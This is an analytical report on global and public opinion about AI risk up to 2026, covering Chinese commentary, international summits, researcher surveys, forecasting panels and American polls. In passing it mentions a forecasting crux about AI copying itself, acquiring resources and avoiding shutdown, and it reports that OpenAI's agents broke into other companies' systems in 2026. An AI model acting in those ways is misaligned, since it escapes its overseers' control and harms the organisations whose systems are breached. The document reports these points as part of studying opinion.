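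Chinese commentators also offered a commercial explanation for Anthropic's position on China. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep Chinese companies away from American technology because cheap Chinese open models threaten his company. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains political weight and a higher valuation when people think its product will decide the fate of nations.

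According to MIRI, Xiao had argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Her criticism of Amodei therefore doesn't show that she dismisses the danger. Someone who accused AI companies of exaggerating for profit would more often be sceptical of extinction risk in the American debate, but in China the accusation is compatible with the safety camp's central belief.

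The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who thought Amodei and his opponents in Washington shared the aim of containing China. The experts were right that both sides wanted to stay ahead. But the two sides have a real dispute over whether a model needs outside evaluation before release, and they would still have it if China had no AI industry.

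A more cynical essay appeared on the Chinese business site Huxiu. 商隐社 (2026), in *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* ("Five men's 'AI doomsday' show"), finds a private interest behind every position:

- Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a reputation for safety raises its price.
- OpenAI was losing money and needed a respectable reason to delay its own share sale.
- Elon Musk's xAI was behind, so a slowdown would help it catch up.
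- Jensen Huang sells the chips, so a slowdown would hurt Nvidia.
- Donald Trump wanted to stop anger about data centres from costing Republicans the midterms.

The essay at least treats accelerationists as suspiciously as their opponents, but this kind of explanation is too easy to construct. If Musk had opposed the slowdown, the writer could have said that a company trying to catch up has to keep going. The essay is stronger on companies' conduct, noting that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee safeguards beforehand. It ends by arguing that debate can't solve a threat that could end humanity, so any threat debate can solve was never that serious. That doesn't follow, since governments have reduced the danger of nuclear war partly by talking.

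### India's summit

The summit series that began at Bletchley changed its name as it moved between countries. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has seven pillars, or chakras, one of which is the trustworthiness of AI systems. The others are human capital, access for social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, economic growth, and the "democratizing" of AI resources, which includes affordable internet connections and infrastructure.

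Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories to the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described all 88 signatories as countries. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The United States signed, a year after refusing to sign in Paris.

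About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley, but they agreed on less about danger. The subject had changed, though this was not a retreat from firm commitments, since Bletchley's signatories hadn't made any. Countries that train no frontier models have much more to gain from cheap access to them than from discussing when to stop training them. Safety researchers still took part in international talks on coordination. At a panel described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, one speaker wanted a slowdown until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe, and the panel discussed what middle powers could do.

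### Africa, Latin America and the Gulf

African governments have mostly asked for more AI on better terms. The African Union's continental strategy of 2024 stresses development, local skills and local data, and warns about depending on foreign technology. African workers have raised a different issue, their pay and working conditions. Time reported in 2023 that a contractor had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and later that year content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union. Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had similar work in mind when they asked regulators to address exploited workers. These governments and workers don't form a single camp, and neither group has much reason to choose between Amodei and Andreessen.

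Dependence is a common worry in Latin America too. Chile's national AI centre has led work on Latam-GPT, an open language model that draws on texts from the region. A country can support open weights to reduce its dependence without sharing Andreessen's belief that AI poses no existential risk.

The Gulf states have the money and energy to buy their way into the AI industry. The United Arab Emirates has released its own open models, called Falcon, and in 2025 it agreed with the United States to build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus gives it computing power, but it still needs American permission to import the best chips. The Emirati company G42 cut ties with Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

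China offered a different deal in July 2026, when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to DW, the signatories included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia and ten African countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees it as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology, and wants more members before she calls it a success. Joining doesn't mean accepting China's views on risk. Brazil, for example, also signed the New Delhi declaration, which the United States signed too.

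The same month, all 193 members of the United Nations were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A Summer of AI Summits Reveals a Widening US-China Divide* (2026). For countries without a frontier lab, a forum like this may matter more than agreement about p(doom), because it gives them a say in rules that others would otherwise write.

### Optimism in cross-national polls

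Polls seem to show that people in Asia are far more hopeful about AI than Americans. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries, mostly online, whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

Ipsos warns that its samples in China, Indonesia, Thailand and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. An online panel can recruit only people who have internet access and are willing to take surveys. That includes most adults in the Netherlands, but in a poorer country it leaves out many farmers, older people and people with little schooling, who may have less to gain from AI and less experience of it.

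The error can be large. Suppose 30% of a country's adults are educated city-dwellers, and 80% of them are optimistic, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true national figure is 52%, but a poll that draws nine out of ten panel members from the first group will show 76%. Adjusting the sample for age and sex won't fix this, because the panel has too few rural and less educated people of every age.

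The Pew Research Center's 2025 poll asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Pew interviewed people face to face in many lower-income countries. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% in South Korea, a rich country. Just 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, so many respondents there were judging something they barely knew.

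Pew didn't poll in China, so its results can't be used to check the 83%. The gap between China and America is more than 40 points, so some of it would probably remain even with better sampling. But the Ipsos question was about products and services, so someone who likes a translation app can answer it positively and still share Zeng Yi's fear of superintelligence.

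## What surveys of researchers and the public show, 2016 to 2026

Low response rates are as much a problem for surveys of AI researchers as unrepresentative online panels are for polls of the public. Most researchers never signed an open letter or explained their views to a journalist, so surveys are the best way to find out what they think, but most don't respond. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Between 2016 and 2023 its respondents came to expect human-level AI much sooner, while their typical estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at about 5%.

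### The AI Impacts series

For its surveys, AI Impacts contacts every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. The venues were two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six conferences and journals in 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define human-level AI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone uses the machines.

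| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of human-level AI | Median chance of an extinction-like outcome | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% or 10% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10% | 38% to 51% |

The figures in the last two columns depend on how the question was worded. One version asks for the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A second asks about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and a third asks about the same outcome when it happens because people can't control the AI. The third version produced the 10% medians, which were higher than the second version's. This is logically inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.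 Respondents probably gave a higher number to a scenario they could picture. AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions to different people, so no respondent had to notice the inconsistency.

A fourth survey, in 2024, drew 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describing them in the title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The researchers answered before most of the events that led company heads to call for a slower pace.

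### Changed minds, new respondents and different wording

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The larger shift followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but AI Impacts had also surveyed researchers from three times as many publication venues, so the 2023 respondents might have been a different mix of researchers. Grace and colleagues checked and found that the added venues had little effect on opinion.

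Turnover among researchers is a bigger problem for comparisons over longer periods. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had started since 2018 and were unlikely to have taken the 2016 survey. Few people enter or leave a field in a single year, so the thirteen-year shift in forecasts from one year to the next is good evidence that many researchers changed their minds at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio.

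The dates themselves are harder to interpret, because they depended on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and asked the other half for the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first group's answers averaged 17 years, or 2040, while the second group's implied 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022, so the forecast moved earlier whichever version is used.

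A second change of wording had a far larger effect. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for even odds was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two events ought to happen at nearly the same time. The occupation questions came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more remote. Whatever the reason, quoting either date alone would be misleading, because the answer depends so heavily on the wording.

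Forecasts on narrower questions changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected dates for these tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them the date moved later.

Some of these forecasts already look very poor. In 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Less than three years later, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. The surveys record what researchers believed, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

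The median probability given for extinction didn't rise even though the forecast dates moved earlier. Researchers had changed their views on when AI would reach these capabilities, but apparently not on how likely people were to keep control of it. Rounding may explain some of this stability, since a person whose real estimate rose from 4% to 6% might write 5% both times.

Respondents may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller, because most people have no practice with probabilities. A true estimate of one in 10,000 would justify much less alarm than one in 20. But respondents could write zero, and in 2022 a quarter of them did.

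The clearest change on priorities came before ChatGPT. The share of respondents who wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022. People who entered the field during those six years could account for much of the rise, but support for safety research had still become a majority opinion in machine learning before any of the well-known changes of mind in 2023.

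These survey results don't sort researchers neatly into camps. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more. So about a third of all respondents were optimists by one measure and worried by the other.

### The 85% who didn't answer

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk might never have opened the survey. Scientific American also criticized the survey, in a report titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

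To see how much nonresponse could matter, suppose 15% of those invited answer, and half of those who answer put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Then 7.5% of everyone invited is known to hold that view. Based on the response rate alone, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the 85% who didn't answer agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

To get near the lower limit, though, worried researchers would have to be much keener to answer than the rest. If they are k times as likely to answer and make up half of the respondents, their true share is 1 / (1 + k):

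- If they are twice as likely to answer, the true share is 33%.
- If they are three times as likely, it is 25%.
- If they are nine times as likely, it is 10%. In that case 75% of the worried researchers answered and only 8% of the others.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that anything like the last case happened. The 2023 invitation described the survey's subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Many respondents received $50, a reason to answer that was unrelated to their opinions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but human extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions.

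AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have motivated these respondents to take a 15-minute survey, and their median was also 5%. This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median. It is less useful for judging the share who gave 10% or more, because two groups with the same median can have different shares of high answers.

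Some of the known biases are in the opposite direction. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction. Women were also less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited.

People in the safety camp were probably more likely than others to answer, as AI Impacts accepts. It seems possible that they were two or three times as likely, but not nine times. The share of invited researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2023 was therefore probably between a quarter and a half. With a share that large, the fear was not a fringe view in machine learning, though the estimate is too uncertain to call it the majority view.

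### The worries researchers name first

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. The team described its results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, published by Responsible AI UK.

The title overstates the findings. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about disinformation, which is happening already. People answering an open question name what comes to mind first, which may leave out a risk they would give a sizeable probability if asked. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents thought that false information, worsening inequality and authoritarian control of populations each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many of the same people must have given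 sizeable chances of extinction, so the priorities of the ethics and safety camps overlap a good deal in this population.

The London survey was larger than any of AI Impacts' surveys but had a response rate of about 4%, according to AI Impacts, a rival in this field. At that rate, if half the respondents hold an opinion, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. To narrow that range, the London team would need to show that the people who replied were typical of those invited.

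Definitions can make survey results hard to interpret, even when the respondents are selected experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. The experts gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion of damage without threatening human survival. An expert could therefore agree with the headline result and have a p(doom) of zero.

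The experts' ranking is more informative than the percentages. The five risks they ranked as most severe included two that the safety camp would have chosen, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, and two that the ethics camp would have chosen, false information and the centralisation of power.

### How fast researchers want AI to develop

Researchers seem to have become more willing to slow AI down, though the surveys asked different questions, which limits the comparison. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. About a third chose a slower rate and slightly more chose a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to the London survey opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour. By autumn 2026, more than half of the researchers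 in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

Part of the increase from a third to over half may come from the wording of the questions. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging can also want OpenAI to train its next model more slowly, and would count as an accelerationist in one survey and a supporter of slowing down in the other. The middle result is hard to interpret, because someone who rejects "as fast as possible" may be happy with the present speed.

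"Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that the camps treat as very different. Dario Amodei wants to slow down and opposes stopping, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop. A researcher who agreed with either would count toward the same majority.

Even so, a real change of opinion is plausible. Between 2023 and 2026, AI began to do much of the leading labs' research, and the heads of those labs asked for limits. A researcher who supported a slower pace in 2023 was siding with an open letter that most company leaders had ignored, but by late 2026 the same researcher was agreeing with Amodei and Altman.

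### Surveys that look for the camps directly

The AI Impacts surveys report opinion as separate numbers, while Severin Field looked for beliefs that go together. He found the two clusters described at the start, which view AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that may escape control. He also asked his 111 experts about the safety camp's terms. Only 21%, or about 23 people, had heard of instrumental convergence, which had been central to Bostrom's case since 2012. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms.

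Field concludes that better explanations of these ideas should come first. If he is right, many sceptics were unfamiliar with the safety camp's argument rather than opposed to it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come before the familiarity. AI Impacts found the same 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject, which suggests that learning the vocabulary doesn't produce the worry. Both results could be true if reading the literature makes people more certain of their 5% estimate without changing it much.

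Doubts about the technology seem to have kept many researchers outside the worried cluster. In a survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Field found much the same. Someone who believes this can accept the whole argument about control and still see no urgency.

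In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out what would change their minds. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, talked, and proposed possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would move the two sides closer together. A useful crux is one that will be answered soon.

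The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began, with the worried side putting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics putting it at 0.12%. Yet both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly everything by the end of the century. They were also fairly close on the chance of a terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried side put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. That forecast used a broader definition, which included a large fall in human well-being. The sceptics mostly expected everything to take longer, which would give people time to adapt.

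The best crux they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would show before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even settling this question would have closed only a small part of the gap, partly because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% gives such evidence a 50% chance of appearing and would go up to 30% on seeing it. That forecaster must then go down to 10% if it doesn't appear. A sceptic at 0.12% who gives the evidence a 10% chance, and would go up to 1% on seeing it, must go down to about 0.02% without it.

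With these invented numbers, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 if the evidence never appears but grows to 29 if it does. Alarming news can therefore drive the camps further apart even when everyone moves in the same direction. This may help explain why the incidents of 2026, which included OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems, persuaded some people to ask for a halt but didn't win over many of their opponents.

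### What forecasters expected in 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

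All three groups probably underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the groups expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. METR later estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by 31 December and pass eight hours in January 2027, three years earlier than the median expert forecast. METR has since changed its tasks, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but the error is too large to come from the change in tasks alone.

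The panel was far more conservative about the economy. The Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The *AI 2027* forecasters, by contrast, thought something similar might well happen before 2028. Superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in 2023, now had slightly shorter timelines than the experts.

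These panels have problems with question wording too. In an earlier round, the Institute described a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say it was the closest match to what had happened. The Institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario, and corrected its report after readers objected. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will agree it was rapid.

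### The American public since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, so it avoids the worst problems of polls that anyone can join online.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
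|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Nearly all the change in concern happened in eight months. That period began just after the release of ChatGPT and included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Concern then stayed at the same level for the next two years, even though AI improved greatly and hundreds of millions of people started to use it.

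Pew put the same question to 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, and 47% were more excited than concerned, while 15% were more concerned than excited. The share of the public that was more concerned was over three times as large. But over half of both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. A specialist can be excited about AI and still want stricter rules for it.

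Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, but other pollsters have asked about it directly. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. A researcher who put the risk of extinction at 5%, the median estimate, would hardly call it "somewhat likely", so most of the public appears more pessimistic than most researchers. However, the question had no time limit, and people who have never had to give a probability may call anything they can imagine "somewhat likely".

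In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles treats it as a puzzle that people can believe in such a danger and carry on as before. Their behavior is less contradictory than it seems, because one person giving up chatbots doesn't make extinction any less likely, and many people who worry about the climate likewise still drive to work.

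### Slower, stopped or regulated

In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half thought the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which was Donald Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

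Support for a full stop depends on the choices people are given. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams reported that in the same month, 68% of likely voters surveyed by the progressive polling group Data for Progress supported a bill by two left-wing members of Congress for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. People often take a middle option when they are offered one. If they can only support or oppose a strict bill, those who want AI to slow down may well support it because it is closer to their view.

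The Data for Progress results came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most of the interviews must have taken place before his warning spread, and it can't have created that majority. Support for the bill varied little by party, from 72% of Democrats to 63% of Republicans, although its sponsors were on the left and the Republican president opposed any slowdown.

Campaign groups have found similar majorities. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, like that for medicines. The Institute was promoting a prohibition and published the survey three days before its superintelligence statement. The polls on SB 1047 had shown how much a sponsor can change such figures through the wording of the questions. AP-NORC's 64% points in the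 same direction and deserves more trust, because AP-NORC has no similar interest in the answer.

People have many reasons to think AI is moving too fast, so majority support for slowing down isn't majority support for the safety camp. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people cared about protecting workers as about keeping AI under human control. Someone who wants both could be persuaded by Josh Hawley, a trade union or the Future of Life Institute.

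### Opinions that cost nothing and opinions that move votes

Although 64% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue in the midterm elections. This is because people can tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast without giving anything up, but voting for a candidate because of AI means accepting that candidate's views on taxes, abortion and everything else.

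Other polls can make the issue look more decisive than it was. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 74% of voters expected AI to become more important in politics, but people can expect this without intending to vote on the issue themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but many of them would probably have disapproved of him on almost any issue.

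A better test would be a conjoint experiment, in which voters choose between pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI and several other issues, and researchers measure how often a candidate's position on AI changes the choice. It would show how much support a candidate could gain by promising to slow AI down, and how much that promise could make up for an unpopular position on taxes.

An issue can affect votes only if voters see a difference between the candidates. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought that either party would handle AI better, so even someone who cared only about AI would have had little reason to prefer a Democrat or a Republican. The local ballot measures on data centres avoided this problem by putting the question directly to voters, who opposed nearly all the projects.
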